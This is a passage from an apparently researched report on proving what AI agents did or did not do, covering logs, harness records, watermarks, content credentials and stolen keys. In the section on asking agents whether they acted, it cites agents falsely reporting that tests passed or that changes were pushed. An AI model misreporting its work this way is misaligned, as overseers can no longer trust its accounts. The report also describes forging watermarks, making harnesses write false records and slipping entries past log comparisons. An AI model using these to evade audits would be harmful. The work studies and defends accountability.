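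Six months may also be too short for an operator that faces a late accusation. *aiAuthZ* can erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the log still passes its checks. If purchaser-17's operator erased the contents of an order's entry after six months and the supplier complained in the seventh, the operator could still prove that the log contained an entry for the order. But unless somebody had kept a copy of the order, the operator couldn't show whether the agent had ordered 10 pallets or 1,000.

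## Showing that an agent did not act

A timber supplier says that the agent purchaser-17 emailed it an order for 1,000 pallets on Monday. The email has no signature, but that doesn't clear the agent, which might have sent it unsigned. The email isn't in the operator's log either, but the operator might have left it out.

To clear itself, the accused needs a complete record of the relevant actions. Tamper-evident logs protect the record's integrity by showing whether anyone has changed the entries since the harness wrote them. But if the harness never logged the email, the hash chain and the witnesses' signatures will look the same as if the agent had never sent it. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for investigating incidents involving several agents, traces this limit to early work on secure logs for untrusted machines.

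Asking the agent whether it acted doesn't help much. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compares agents' reports of their work with their session logs. In one report, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, but the log contained only searches through the test files. In another, the agent claimed to have pushed its changes to a shared repository, but the log contained no push. An agent that reports things it never did might also confess to a violation it never committed, so its confession needs as much support as its denial. The comparison also depends on complete session logs, and logs aren't always complete.

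### Sixteen frameworks and a harness that wrote falsely

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, investigated whether someone who wasn't present can check a harness's record. They had a language model read the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and cite a file and line for each verdict. None of the frameworks kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen had nothing of the kind, and the other three had only a log that the software wrote about itself. A model from a second company agreed with 15 of the 16 verdicts and also found no framework that qualified. Human annotators rechecked some verdicts on other features, but none of these sixteen.

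The researchers then made aider, a coding harness, write false records in 28 runs. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in the other 14 it added a paragraph in which the model claimed to have rerun all the tests successfully. Aider's hash chain passed its check every time. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* cites this result.

Logs can also lose entries without anyone tampering with them. SWE-agent, another coding harness, accepts one tool call at a time. If the model sends three, SWE-agent rejects the reply, prompts the model for a single call, and saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In 28 runs with GPT-5.5, 37 of the model's 412 tool calls were missing from the record. SWE-agent had refused to run nearly all of them, so they had no effect outside the harness. But an operator that handed over these logs in good faith could appear to have deleted evidence.

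Dai and colleagues also tested whether readers could spot a false record. They copied 115 genuine records and removed, rewrote or added one entry in each copy. Three AI models and a panel of people then judged the originals and the copies separately.

| Reader | Altered copies flagged | Genuine records flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
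| Human panel, by majority of three | 37% | 10% |

Gemini caught the most alterations but also flagged two in five genuine records as suspect. The researchers had refined their alterations until another model couldn't reliably identify the altered copy when shown both versions together, so readers would probably do better against a careless forger.

Missing entries were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked directly whether aider's records were faithful, Claude rejected 7 of the 14 with a missing reply and 5 of the 13 honest ones. DeepSeek rejected a larger share of the honest records than of the incomplete ones. Both did much better with the invented paragraph, which Claude caught in all 14 records and DeepSeek in 11. The models also overestimated, by 18 to 55 percentage points, how much of their evidence came from sources other than the agent's own words.

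### A second record outside the harness

Any harness has to call a model and act on a computer, so Dai and colleagues logged both activities in a ledger separate from the harness's own record. One process logged every message between the harness and the model, and another logged the programs that ran and the files that changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's record. Anything that appeared only in the ledger was an omission, and anything that appeared only in the harness's record was an invention or a rewrite.

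Their best test used 84 runs with GPT-5.5 and comparison rules fixed beforehand. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. It raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records. It reported missing entries in 15 of them, but SWE-agent really had dropped those tool calls. The rules also flagged every record that the researchers compared with the wrong run's ledger, so they weren't too lenient to flag anything.

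The comparison detected 109 of 115 altered records from runs with DeepSeek, but its false-alarm rate there is harder to judge. Harnesses legitimately add some text of their own, which the rules have to exempt. The comparison flagged 37 of the 115 genuine records when it used only the exemptions named in advance, and one when it used the full list, but the researchers had added some of the exemptions on that list after reading the records.

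To test whether a forger who knew the rules could find gaps in them, the researchers gave a model the rules and the ledger and had it add one false entry to each of 100 records. The comparison caught all 65 attempts that used new text but missed all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence elsewhere in the record. After the first 50 attempts, the researchers wrote a stricter rule, which caught all of the next 50. In a dispute over purchaser-17, a second copy of a genuine order for 10 pallets could look like another order.

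A harness can also cause the ledger to record false information. In another experiment, the harness reported a failed test as passed, both to the model and in its own record, so the logged messages contained the same false result. The log of programs revealed the error in all 11 runs where this happened, because it contained the failure code the test program had returned.

The ledger belongs to the operator, who could rewrite it. But the company that hosted the model had kept its own copies of the 708 calls in the main test, and all of them matched the ledger exactly. An accused operator could therefore point to a record it had no power to change. However, when the researchers later tested two more harnesses, the host returned copies of only about three-quarters of the calls, so a gap in those copies would be poor evidence that the agent had done nothing.

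### Two histories with the same records

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* explains why careful reading cannot replace a missing record. It considers claims such as "a person approved every email the agent sent outside the firm in March". Before anyone examines the evidence, the claim must specify the policy, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim, who writes those records, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The verdict is "supported", "contradicted" or "undecidable".

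If an agent's log contains two approved emails, the agent may have sent only those two, or it may also have sent a third without approval and left it out of the log. An auditor who has only the log can't tell these cases apart, so they must give the same verdict in both on the claim that the agent sent no unapproved email. "Supported" would be wrong if the agent sent the third email, and "contradicted" would be wrong if it didn't, which leaves "undecidable". Signing the log doesn't help, because the signatures would also be the same in both cases.

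An auditor can use an independent record to distinguish the two histories. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* assumes that independent writers, such as a mail gateway run by another team, accurately record whatever passes through them. It also assumes that the audited party (the agent and the people who run it) may omit actions but never invents them. Under these assumptions, a single email that the agent sent without approval contradicts the firm's claim. Supporting the claim is harder, because the auditor needs independent records that would have revealed any violation.

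A missing approval counts as a violation only if the log of approvals is complete. In the paper's example, the server that grants approvals lost an hour of its log while moving to new storage. The verdict on an email from that hour is "undecidable", because its approval may have been in the lost part.

The example's fourth email came from the agent's account and matches no approval. The gateway recorded it, but the agent's log doesn't contain it. The agent may have sent it by a route that bypassed the log, the log may have dropped the entry, or a person may have used the same account. The verdict stays "undecidable" until another record shows which program or person sent the email. An employee who shares the account could produce the same evidence to frame the agent, even if the gateway's records were all accurate. The paper's records are invented for teaching, and it doesn't test the method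 on real disputes.

### When the independent writer may be lying

It is reasonable to assume that outside records are accurate when a firm checks its agent against its own mail gateway, but not when the outside party may be the impostor. Suppose the claim is that purchaser-17 sent no email to the timber supplier on Monday, and every email must pass through a gateway that records which agent sent it. Whether the gateway's records are enough to check this claim depends on how the gateway's owner might lie.

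| What the owner might do | Record contains no email | Record contains an email |
|---|---|---|
| Neither invent nor omit entries | Supported | Contradicted |
| Omit entries but not invent them | Undecidable | Contradicted |
| Invent entries but not omit them | Supported | Undecidable |
| Invent and omit entries | Undecidable | Undecidable |

If the gateway's owner might be lying, more histories are possible and none are ruled out, so evidence that couldn't support a claim before still can't. But one exception is no longer enough to contradict a claim, because the owner may have made it up. The agent's signature on the email would make it enough, provided nobody had stolen the key or tricked the agent into signing.

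An innocent agent benefits most when the owner might invent entries but not omit them. An accuser who wants to frame purchaser-17 has a reason to add incriminating entries but usually no reason to delete them. If the accuser's own records, saved before the dispute, contain no such email, that absence is good evidence for the agent.

Whoever keeps the log of approvals could also frame an agent by deleting an approval, which would make a permitted email look like a violation. In the paper's example, the server signs each approval, so an agent that keeps its copy can prove that the approval existed. *Certificate Transparency with Privacy* (2017) describes a similar protection for public logs of website certificates. The log's operator signs a promise to include each entry, and anyone holding that promise can prove, without revealing the entry, that the operator broke it.

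The assumption that the audited party never invents actions can also be wrong, since an employee of a hosting company could plant an entry in purchaser-17's log. The comparison in *Hearsay* can expose such an entry but doesn't show who wrote it.

Adding a witness between the two sides helps only if the witness is honest. Robie and Yoon's *CLARINET* starts from a dispute that can arise in two ways. The sender might send a properly signed order for 10 pallets, and the receiver might replace it with an order for 1,000 and an invalid signature. Or the sender might send the order for 1,000 with an invalid signature, to deny it later, and log an order for 10. The two conflicting logs are the same in both cases.

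In their protocol, a witness signs and forwards each message, and participants later compare what the others say about it. A participant that can't tell which of two others is lying lowers its rating of both slightly, but if it is certain, it lowers the culprit's rating sharply. Robie and Yoon prove that no honest participant receives a harsher penalty than a dishonest one over the same message. Still, honest participants can lose some reputation for things they didn't do. That may be tolerable if others only choose them less often as witnesses, but a lowered reputation would be a poor basis for banning an agent.

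### What a usable alibi needs

A log can show that an agent did not act only if every relevant action must pass through it. *Accountable authentication with privacy protection* (Dauterman, Lin and colleagues, 2023) presents Larch, a system that meets this condition for website logins. Larch splits each login secret between the user's device and a log service, so that neither can log in alone. As a toy example, the secret 7 could be split into the shares 9 and 8, whose sum, 17, leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 10. Either share alone reveals nothing about the secret. At each login, the device and the service jointly compute the answer that the website expects, and the service stores an encrypted record of the website's name that only the user can read.

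Dauterman and colleagues designed Larch to help people find out which accounts an intruder had entered, but it would also suit purchaser-17. If a marketplace says that the agent logged in on Monday, and an honest log service has no record from that day, then nobody used the agent's split secret. How much this proves depends on the type of login:

- With a password, Larch reliably records only an intruder's first login to each website, because the intruder learns the password and can reuse it. A password stolen from the website itself leaves no record at all.
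- With FIDO2, the standard behind passkeys, every login needs a new signature that the device and the service make together, so Larch records them all.

Even with FIDO2, an intruder who gets in once may be able to add another login method to the account and avoid Larch from then on.

Someone other than the operator also needs to hold a checkpoint from before the dispute, so that the operator can't tailor its records to the accusation. Gaps in the records are dangerous even if the operator is honest, because an impostor who knew that the gateway would be offline for an hour could stage the violation then, when the records couldn't show that purchaser-17 did not act.

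The operator also needs to present the alibi without exposing its other business. Purchaser-17's full log would show the supplier what its competitors charge. *vCause* (2026), a system for auditing machines in the cloud, can prove that a log contains no entry matching a given query. It keeps the entries in a searchable tree of hashes, so a checker can follow the path to where a matching entry would be and confirm that it isn't there. The proof reveals only the hashes alongside that path. If the log contains entries about the supplier, a further search can show that none came after a given time. These proofs only show that an entry is missing from the log, so the log still has to cover every email. *Private Proofs of When and Where* (2026) suggests a physical equivalent, in which people could prove that they weren't at a crime scene without revealing where they were.

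*When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends showing affected people only the action that involved them, its claimed basis, the provider responsible and the available remedy. That would be enough for a supplier disputing the terms of a real order. But a supplier complaining about an order the agent denies sending also needs evidence that the operator hasn't withheld anything.

The accused needs access to the other side's evidence too. *HANSARD* notes that defendants routinely cannot inspect the proprietary systems that produce evidence against them. If a marketplace's fraud software flags purchaser-17, the agent's operator can't offer a relevant alibi without knowing what the agent allegedly did and when.

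### Unrecorded copies and accounts

Even a perfect record of purchaser-17 covers only that copy of the agent and the accounts it uses. The operator could have broken the rules by running another copy on a rented server with a new account. Keita and Homan acknowledge a similar gap in their system for verifying experiments. The system counts every run made under its recorder, so researchers can't hide failed ones, but it can't count runs made elsewhere.

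Restricting the agent's network access answers part of this objection. In the main test in *Hearsay*, each harness could reach the outside world only through the logging process, and no other connection succeeded in any of the 84 runs. This rules out a hidden route for the copy under observation, but a second copy could still have acted from another machine.

If the operator rents its model from another company, that company's records may help show that the agent did not act. Calls from a second copy of the agent would appear in those records if it used the same customer account, but the operator could use a different account or model. A developer that runs its own models, as OpenAI did in the RubyGems case, has no such outside record.

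The argument from two histories applies here too. If an operator could be using a machine that nobody else can observe, no record can support the claim that none of the operator's agents committed the violation. The operator may be able to support a narrower claim, such as that nobody used purchaser-17's key or accounts on Monday. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), which builds on the result in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, requires certain records of decisions to state what they do not establish. An alibi should also make its limits clear by listing the keys, accounts, machines and period it covers.

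Showing that a particular account did not act is often enough. If a marketplace accuses purchaser-17 of making forbidden requests from its account, the operator can answer with a complete record of that account. The marketplace could reply that the operator used a hidden copy under another name, but it would need new evidence connecting that copy to the operator. Any other operator with access to a suitable model could also have run a hidden copy, so the possibility alone doesn't single out this operator.

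## Content provenance and watermarks

Some violations consist of content, such as a threatening letter, a fabricated video or malicious code that supposedly came from a particular company's model. The observer may have only a file that somebody passed on, with no account to check and no log of who made it. Signed metadata attached to the file can connect it to its source, and so can a watermark, which is a pattern hidden in the words, pixels or sound. Researchers have mostly asked how easily someone can remove these marks to hide where content came from. An innocent provider also has to worry that someone will put its mark on content it never produced.

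### Signed metadata

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) maintains an open standard for signed metadata, Content Credentials. Suppose a company's image generator makes a picture of a burning warehouse. The process has five steps:

1. The generator writes a manifest, a set of statements about the picture, such as when it was made and that AI made it.
2. It computes a hash of the picture and adds it to the manifest.
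3. It signs the manifest with its private key and includes the matching certificate.
4. It embeds the manifest in the file.
5. A viewer's software recomputes the hash, checks the signature, and looks for the certificate's issuer on a trust list.

If someone edits the picture to add a rival's logo to the warehouse, the hash no longer matches. A valid credential shows that a particular signer made the statements in it and that nobody has changed them or the picture since. C2PA stresses that it doesn't make the statements true. The viewer therefore depends on the trust list to keep out careless and dishonest signers. Any organisation that issues certificates can join the list if it meets the published requirements, according to C2PA (2025).

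Editing weakens the evidence. When compatible software edits a picture, it adds a new manifest and records the original as an "ingredient", along with the original's credential. But the file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so a viewer can't check that the old credential belongs to that picture and has to rely on the editing software's record that it checked. A dishonest signer on the trust list could take a genuine credential from one of the company's harmless pictures and list that picture as the origin of a fabricated one.

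### The Nikon Z6 III

In 2025, Nikon enabled its Z6 III camera to sign photos under the C2PA standard. That September, Z6 III owner Adam Horshack showed that the camera would sign pictures it had not taken. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reports that he used a camera without the signing function to photograph a graphic reading "Hacked by Horshack!" A second camera then signed the image because of a flaw in its multiple-exposure mode. He later obtained a valid signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane.

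Without stealing a key, Horshack obtained a genuine signature and a matching hash for an image of a scene the camera had never photographed. An impostor could have used the same flaw to make a fabricated photo of a violation look like a record of a real event.

Nikon suspended the service, but this only stopped new users from installing certificates, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) explains. The company then said it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. Even so, Horshack showed that other checking sites still accepted the falsified images, according to heise online's *Photo news*. Revocation protects only people whose software checks for it. It also hurts honest photographers, because a checker can't distinguish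 their signed photos from forgeries that exploited the flaw, so those photos would have lost much of their value as alibis.

### How a text watermark works

Metadata is easy to lose, since anyone can copy the text out of a document or take a screenshot of a picture, but a watermark is part of the content itself. In *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) proposed a design that many later researchers have built on or attacked.

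A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the watermarking software uses a secret key and the previous token to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list. It then slightly raises the model's scores for the green tokens, so the model picks them more often. Anyone with the key can reconstruct the lists and count the green tokens in a text.

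The detector turns this count into a z-score, which measures how far the count is above what chance would produce:

*z* = (*G* − *γL*) / √(*Lγ*(1 − *γ*))

Here *G* is the number of green tokens, *L* is the length of the text, and *γ* is the share of the vocabulary that is green at each step. Suppose *γ* is a quarter and a threatening letter is 300 tokens long. Without a watermark, it should contain about 75 green tokens. If it contains 120, then

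*z* = (120 − 75) / √(300 × 0.25 × 0.75) = 45 / 7.5 = 6.

An unmarked text would score that high by chance about one time in a billion. A common threshold is 4, which this letter would reach with 105 green tokens.

The result is much weaker for short texts. If 8 tokens in a 20-token threat are green, the share is the same 40%, but the z-score is only about 1.5. Computer code is also difficult to mark, because the next token often has to be a particular bracket or name, so the software can't favor a green one.

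The one-in-a-billion figure covers only coincidence, not a forger who picks green tokens on purpose. Anyone with the key can do that easily, so, as with HMAC receipts, whoever can check the mark can also fake it. Providers therefore have a good reason to keep the key private, but outsiders must then trust the provider to say whether a text carries its mark.

### Stealing the pattern

A forger can also fake a watermark without the key by learning enough of its pattern from the provider's output. In an early experiment, *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) trained one model to imitate another's watermarked text. The imitator's harmful replies typically had watermark scores that unmarked text would reach only about once in 500 times.

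Jovanović, Staab and Vechev (2024), in *Watermark Stealing in Large Language Models*, automated a more effective attack. They collected 30,000 responses from a watermarked model and looked for token sequences that appeared more often there than in another model's output. These sequences were probably green, so the attacker made its own model more likely to generate them. The queries would have cost $42 at ChatGPT's prices at the time.

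Jovanović and colleagues set the detector to flag only one in 1,000 ordinary texts by mistake. Against a watermark that earlier researchers had considered safe, over 80% of the forged texts were of good quality and passed as genuine. Forging harmful replies worked just as well, succeeding 83% and 87% of the time against two models. One of those models had itself refused every harmful request, so its owner could truthfully say that it would not have written such a reply, but the detector would still attribute the reply to it. The experiments used small open models, and the team knew of no text watermark in commercial use at the time.

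In *MarkSec*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested two forging attacks on the green-list design, with 100 forged texts in each of four settings. With the newer attack, DE-MARK, 98–100% of the texts passed the detector, and 47–64% also met a quality standard. With the 2024 attack, no more than 1% passed.

This doesn't show that the 2024 attack has stopped working, because Li and colleagues used different models and let each attack have its own helper models and budget. DE-MARK also needs more access, including the marked model's scores for possible next tokens. But the gap does show that a success rate from one laboratory set-up is a poor guide to the risk for a particular provider. Attacks also keep changing. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one that changes how it uses the stolen pattern as it writes.

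Forged watermarks may leave detectable traces. *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (2024) tests whether a watermarked text came from the key holder or from someone who had learned the pattern. An accused provider could use such a test in its defense, although the result would be more credible if an independent party ran it.

### Edits that keep the mark

An impostor can often change a few words in a genuine watermarked text instead of forging a whole one. Pang, Hu and colleagues call this piggyback spoofing in *No Free Lunch in LLM Watermarking* (2024). In their example, a watermarked model wrote an accurate paragraph about Alan Turing. They changed his year of birth to 1950, his nationality to American, and one of his fields from chemistry to musicology, and the watermark's z-score stayed at 5.98.

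Suppose the 300-token letter was originally a polite reminder, and someone turns it into a threat by replacing three tokens. Each replacement can change the colour of that token and of the next one, because each token's green and red lists depend on the token before it. At worst, the letter loses 6 of its 120 green tokens, and its z-score falls only from 6 to 5.2.

Pang and colleagues also had GPT-4 change fewer than three words in each watermarked text to make it false or reverse its meaning. About 94% of the edited texts still scored above 4. Of the 100 that the researchers read, 92 were fluent and had become inaccurate or reversed in meaning. In *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025), a much heavier edit turned praise into a harsh attack but reduced the share of green tokens only from 95% to 85%.

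A stricter threshold won't solve this. Providers want watermarks to survive light editing so that users can't easily remove them, but such watermarks will also survive an added "not". Pang and colleagues conclude that a robust watermark alone can't prove that content is authentic. If a provider keeps its users' outputs and can find the original text, it could still clear itself by producing that text from a log with an independent checkpoint.

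### Forged marks in pictures and sound

Many image generators gradually turn random noise into a picture, and some watermarks put a secret pattern in that starting noise. The 2025 survey *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* explains that an attacker can estimate the noise from a marked picture and reuse it, either to generate a new picture or to add the mark to an existing one. The survey compares this to a replay, because the attacker copies a valid mark without learning how to make one. Spammers similarly re-send emails that have valid signatures.

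An attacker may need only one watermarked picture to forge a provider's watermark. *Forging and Removing Latent-Noise Diffusion Watermarks Using a Single Image* (2025) reports almost perfect success against three watermarks, averaged over 200 examples, even when the attacker used a substitute for part of the provider's model. But the test counted a forgery as successful if fewer than 5% of unmarked pictures would match the watermark as closely. A provider using that threshold would wrongly claim up to one in 20 unmarked pictures as its own, so a real detector would probably be stricter and reject some of these forgeries.

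Watermarks that identify individual customers put those customers at risk of false attribution. *CSGuard* (2026) describes how an attacker could reuse the watermark from a legitimate user's generated picture in a malicious one, so that the detector attributes it to that user.

Several new defenses target the copying of watermarks. *SemBind* (2026) ties the mark to the picture's meaning, so a pattern copied from a picture of a garden should not fit a picture of a riot. *Rethinking Forgery Attacks on Semantic Watermarks in Black-Box Settings* (2026) argues that an attacker without the provider's own model can't avoid some distortion, and uses that distortion to reject forgeries before reading the mark. Someone inside the provider's company would not face this limit.

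An attacker can use an audio watermark to discredit a genuine recording. *The Watermark Shortcut* (2026) trained a fake-voice detector on examples in which the watermark was correlated with fake speech. The detector learned to treat the watermark as a sign of fakery, so adding it to real speech made the detector more likely to call that speech fake. An accuser could add the watermark to a recording that would have cleared the accused. A detector trained without watermarks was not vulnerable.

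### Signatures inside the content

*Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (2023) proposed building a digital signature into the generated text. Anyone can check the signature with the provider's public key, so observers don't have to trust the provider's private detector.

Using a signature makes a watermark less robust to edits, because an ordinary signature fails if a single character of the signed message changes. *Ideal Attribution and Faithful Watermarks for Language Models* (2025) combines a signature with an error-correcting code, which can recover information from damaged text. It proves that, in a simplified model of text generation, nobody without the private key can forge the mark. But the combination tolerates fewer changes than the code alone.

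*Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures* (2026) looks for signatures that tolerate some changes. Such signatures would help when someone corrects a spelling mistake or loses a line while copying. But a signature that tolerates more changes in wording also leaves more room for an edit that reverses the meaning.

A more promising approach is to use two watermarks, one that survives edits and one that is broken by them. *Tracing Provenance and Detecting Tampering with Complementary LLM Watermarks* (2026) does this in a system named Cocktail. If a detector finds both watermarks, the text is probably unchanged since the model wrote it. If it finds only the one that survives edits, the model probably wrote the original text and somebody changed it later. That would be correct for the altered Turing paragraph, although the detector still couldn't identify who made the changes.

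### Marking duties in the EU and California

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to add machine-readable marks to AI-generated audio, images, video and text. Professional users of AI systems must label deepfakes and some AI-generated text on matters of public interest. Systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary guide to these duties.

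The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2025) took effect on the same day. It requires generative AI providers with more than a million monthly users to offer a free tool that checks whether their system made or altered an image, video or recording. Providers must also embed hidden disclosures and offer users a visible one, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Large platforms must detect standard provenance data from 2027, and makers of new cameras and other recording devices must offer hidden disclosures from 2028, according to a legislative digest carried by CalMatters.

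These laws are mainly meant to tell people that content came from AI, and some of their requirements could make framing easier. The European code calls for robust marks where technically feasible, but robust marks also survive malicious edits. Public detectors can also help forgers. Pang and colleagues found that an attacker can use a text detector's confidence scores to produce a convincing forgery, although adding carefully chosen noise to the scores counteracts this. California's law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help with a threatening letter.

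### The tool, its user and the sender

The table gives the most that an observer can conclude from each mark, assuming nobody has stolen a key.

| Mark | If it is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Content Credential | The signer vouched for this exact file | Someone may have removed it, or the tool never added one |
| Robust watermark | Some of the content probably came from the provider's model, unless someone copied the mark | The content may come from elsewhere, or be too short or too heavily edited |
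| Embedded signature | The provider's system produced the signed content | The content may come from elsewhere, or someone may have changed it |

A provider can't clear itself by showing that a malicious file lacks its watermark, because watermarks are easy to remove. When Li and colleagues had a language model rewrite watermarked news and web text, the detector no longer flagged between 67% and 100% of the texts it had originally flagged, depending on the watermark and the model.

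Even a genuine watermark identifies only the model that produced the content, not who used it. An impostor who wants a threatening letter with a company's watermark can pay to use the company's model and ask it for a sternly worded letter. If the RubyGems packages had carried an OpenAI watermark, observers could have concluded that an OpenAI model probably wrote the code, but they could not have told whether OpenAI's own agents or a customer had used the model.

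C2PA's core standard leaves out the identity of the person who used the tool, partly to protect privacy. An extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add a signature that is separate from the tool's. Observers can then distinguish the tool that made a picture from the person or organisation vouching for it.

The person who posts an image may have had no part in making it. Suppose a firm generates a picture of a burning warehouse for a safety leaflet, and both the firm and the generator sign it. A stranger then posts the picture with a caption claiming that a competitor's warehouse is on fire. Both signatures are still valid, but the violation is in the caption and the decision to post it. To blame the firm, an observer would need evidence that it made the post, such as a signed record of the upload.

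## Stolen keys and forged signatures

A signed record of an upload can tie a post to a firm only while nobody else has the firm's key. If a thief copies the private key of purchaser-17, the agent in the timber examples, the thief's orders pass every check that the agent's own orders do. Stealing a key takes more effort than opening a free account under a misleading name, but it does more harm to the accused because observers who have learned to ignore names will still trust a signature.

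Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied malicious Windows programs with digital signatures in *Understanding the Status and Strategies of the Code Signing Abuse Ecosystem*. Among 23,252 misused certificates from publicly trusted issuers, they attributed 284 to a stolen key or an intruder on the publisher's signing machine. They could not determine the method for 22,650 others, so the true number may be much higher. They also found 193 certificates obtained by posing as a real developer, which frames the developer without stealing its key.

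### Four cases of stolen or exposed credentials

Stuxnet was a program built to sabotage industrial equipment, and its target was probably in Iran. It installed drivers, files that Windows loads with extensive privileges. *W32 Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) reports that someone signed one driver on 25 January 2010 with a valid certificate belonging to Realtek, a large hardware maker. Anyone who relied on the signature would have thought Realtek published the driver. An antivirus firm reported the malware on 17 June, and Verisign, which had issued the certificate, revoked it on 16 July. The next day another firm found a driver signed with a certificate belonging to a second company, JMicron.

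No investigator has publicly established how the keys got out. Both companies had offices in the same Taiwanese science park, so Falliere and colleagues suggested that a thief had entered the buildings. Securelist's *Stuxnet signed certificates frequently asked questions* raised two other possibilities, an insider or a password-stealing program. The companies' best defense was circumstantial. Neither had an obvious reason to sabotage industrial plants, and a second company's signature made theft a better explanation than either company having written the malware. An AI developer accused of breaking an agreement with a rival would find this defense harder to use, since the rival could easily name a motive.

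In 2023, hackers whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558 and links to China read the email of 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a US government panel, reports in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) that the hackers had a Microsoft key created in 2016. They used it to sign forged tokens, which the email service accepted as proof that a user had logged in. Each token identified a real user, so the hackers' visits looked like people reading their own mail.

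The US State Department noticed the intrusion because its staff had written an alert for unusual mailbox access, using a log that Microsoft supplied only with a more expensive licence. Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen users' passwords or compromised their devices. On that theory, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre spent two days gathering victims' devices, which were not involved. Ten days after the State Department called, Microsoft realised that its identity system had never issued the hackers' tokens.

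The tokens stolen from Salesloft in 2025 were bearer tokens, so the thief did not need to sign anything. Salesloft's Drift is an AI chatbot for company websites, and the tokens gave it access to customers' Salesforce databases. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how a thief used them to export data from 8 August until at least 18 August. The requests came in under Drift's authorization. The thief deleted the query jobs afterwards, but Salesforce's logs survived. Larsen and colleagues published the software names and internet addresses the thief had used, including exit points of the anonymity network Tor, so customers could look for them in those logs.

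Salesloft told customers on 20 August to reconnect Drift, but its notice did not mention stolen tokens (Krebs on Security, 2025). Google warned of the stolen tokens six days later. A customer who found the strange queries in the meantime could reasonably have blamed the chatbot. Salesloft later confirmed that intruders had been in its development platform between March and June, according to McDermott Will & Emery's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*.

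Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, exposed far more credentials. On 31 January 2026, researchers at the security company Wiz found that anyone could read the API keys of all its registered agents, about 1.5 million, and post as any of them. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports the exposure but no impersonation. Moltbook closed access to the keys that evening, but for another 75 minutes anyone could rewrite existing posts without a key, and Wiz changed one as a test. If the agents had signed their posts with private keys stored elsewhere, readers could have detected such edits. Without signatures, an old post is poor evidence against the agent named on it, and an operator whose agent really wrote something shameful can plausibly deny it.

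### Which signatures still count

Suppose a thief copies purchaser-17's key on day 1. The operator discovers the theft on day 30, and the issuer revokes the certificate on day 31. The timber supplier holds four orders with valid signatures. Whether they still count depends on when the revocation takes effect.

| Order | Effective on day 31 | Effective on day 1 | All signatures void |
|---|---|---|---|
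| Genuine, signed before the theft | Counts | Counts | Rejected |
| Forged on day 10 | Counts | Rejected | Rejected |
| Genuine, signed on day 20 | Counts | Rejected | Rejected |
| Forged on day 40 with a date before the theft | Counts, unless the supplier needs an outside timestamp | Counts, unless the supplier needs an outside timestamp | Rejected |

After a key is stolen, any rule for voiding its signatures will misattribute at least one order. A cutoff date set too late leaves the operator liable for orders the thief signed, and voiding every signature lets the operator escape liability for orders it signed itself.

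*The Broken Shield* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2018) measured how issuers handle this choice for Windows software. Issuers had set the wrong date for 62 certificates, which left 402 malicious files with valid signatures. They took an average of 171.4 days to revoke a compromised certificate after malware signed with it appeared, so 31 days would be much faster than average. In the newer data from Zhao and colleagues, issuers had revoked only 17.56% of the certificates used to sign malware.

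Backdating a revocation to the day a key was stolen also requires knowing when that was. Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 obtained the key through an intrusion in 2021, but has no specific evidence for this. The earliest known misuse was in mid-May 2023, but the Cyber Safety Review Board heard that it may have started earlier, since the usual logs went back only 30 days. The Board's review also gives conflicting dates. In one passage Microsoft invalidates the key on 24 June, and in another it discovers on 26 June that the hackers were using the key.

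The standard format for revocation lists has a separate field, the invalidity date, for the day when someone is known or suspected to have compromised the key. An issuer could enter day 1 as the invalidity date and day 31 as the revocation date. But Windows has never supported the invalidity date, according to a message in the CA/Browser Forum's *Invalidity Date* discussion. Two observers with different software could therefore disagree about whether the order forged on day 10 is valid.

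The last order in the table is a case of backdating, since a thief with the key can write any time into a record. A stamp from an outside timestamping authority guards against this. The IETF's *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* lists, as a main use of timestamps, letting people keep relying on signatures made before a certificate was revoked. Pinkas, in *Requirements for Time-Stamping Authorities*, requires the stamp to predate both the certificate's expiry and its revocation date.

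An order that first reaches the authority on day 40 fails the second condition, whatever date the thief wrote in it. A genuine order that the supplier neglected to have stamped also fails, so suppliers have a reason to get each order stamped as soon as it arrives. Stamping doesn't expose the order forged on day 10, because the thief or the unsuspecting supplier could have had it stamped that day.

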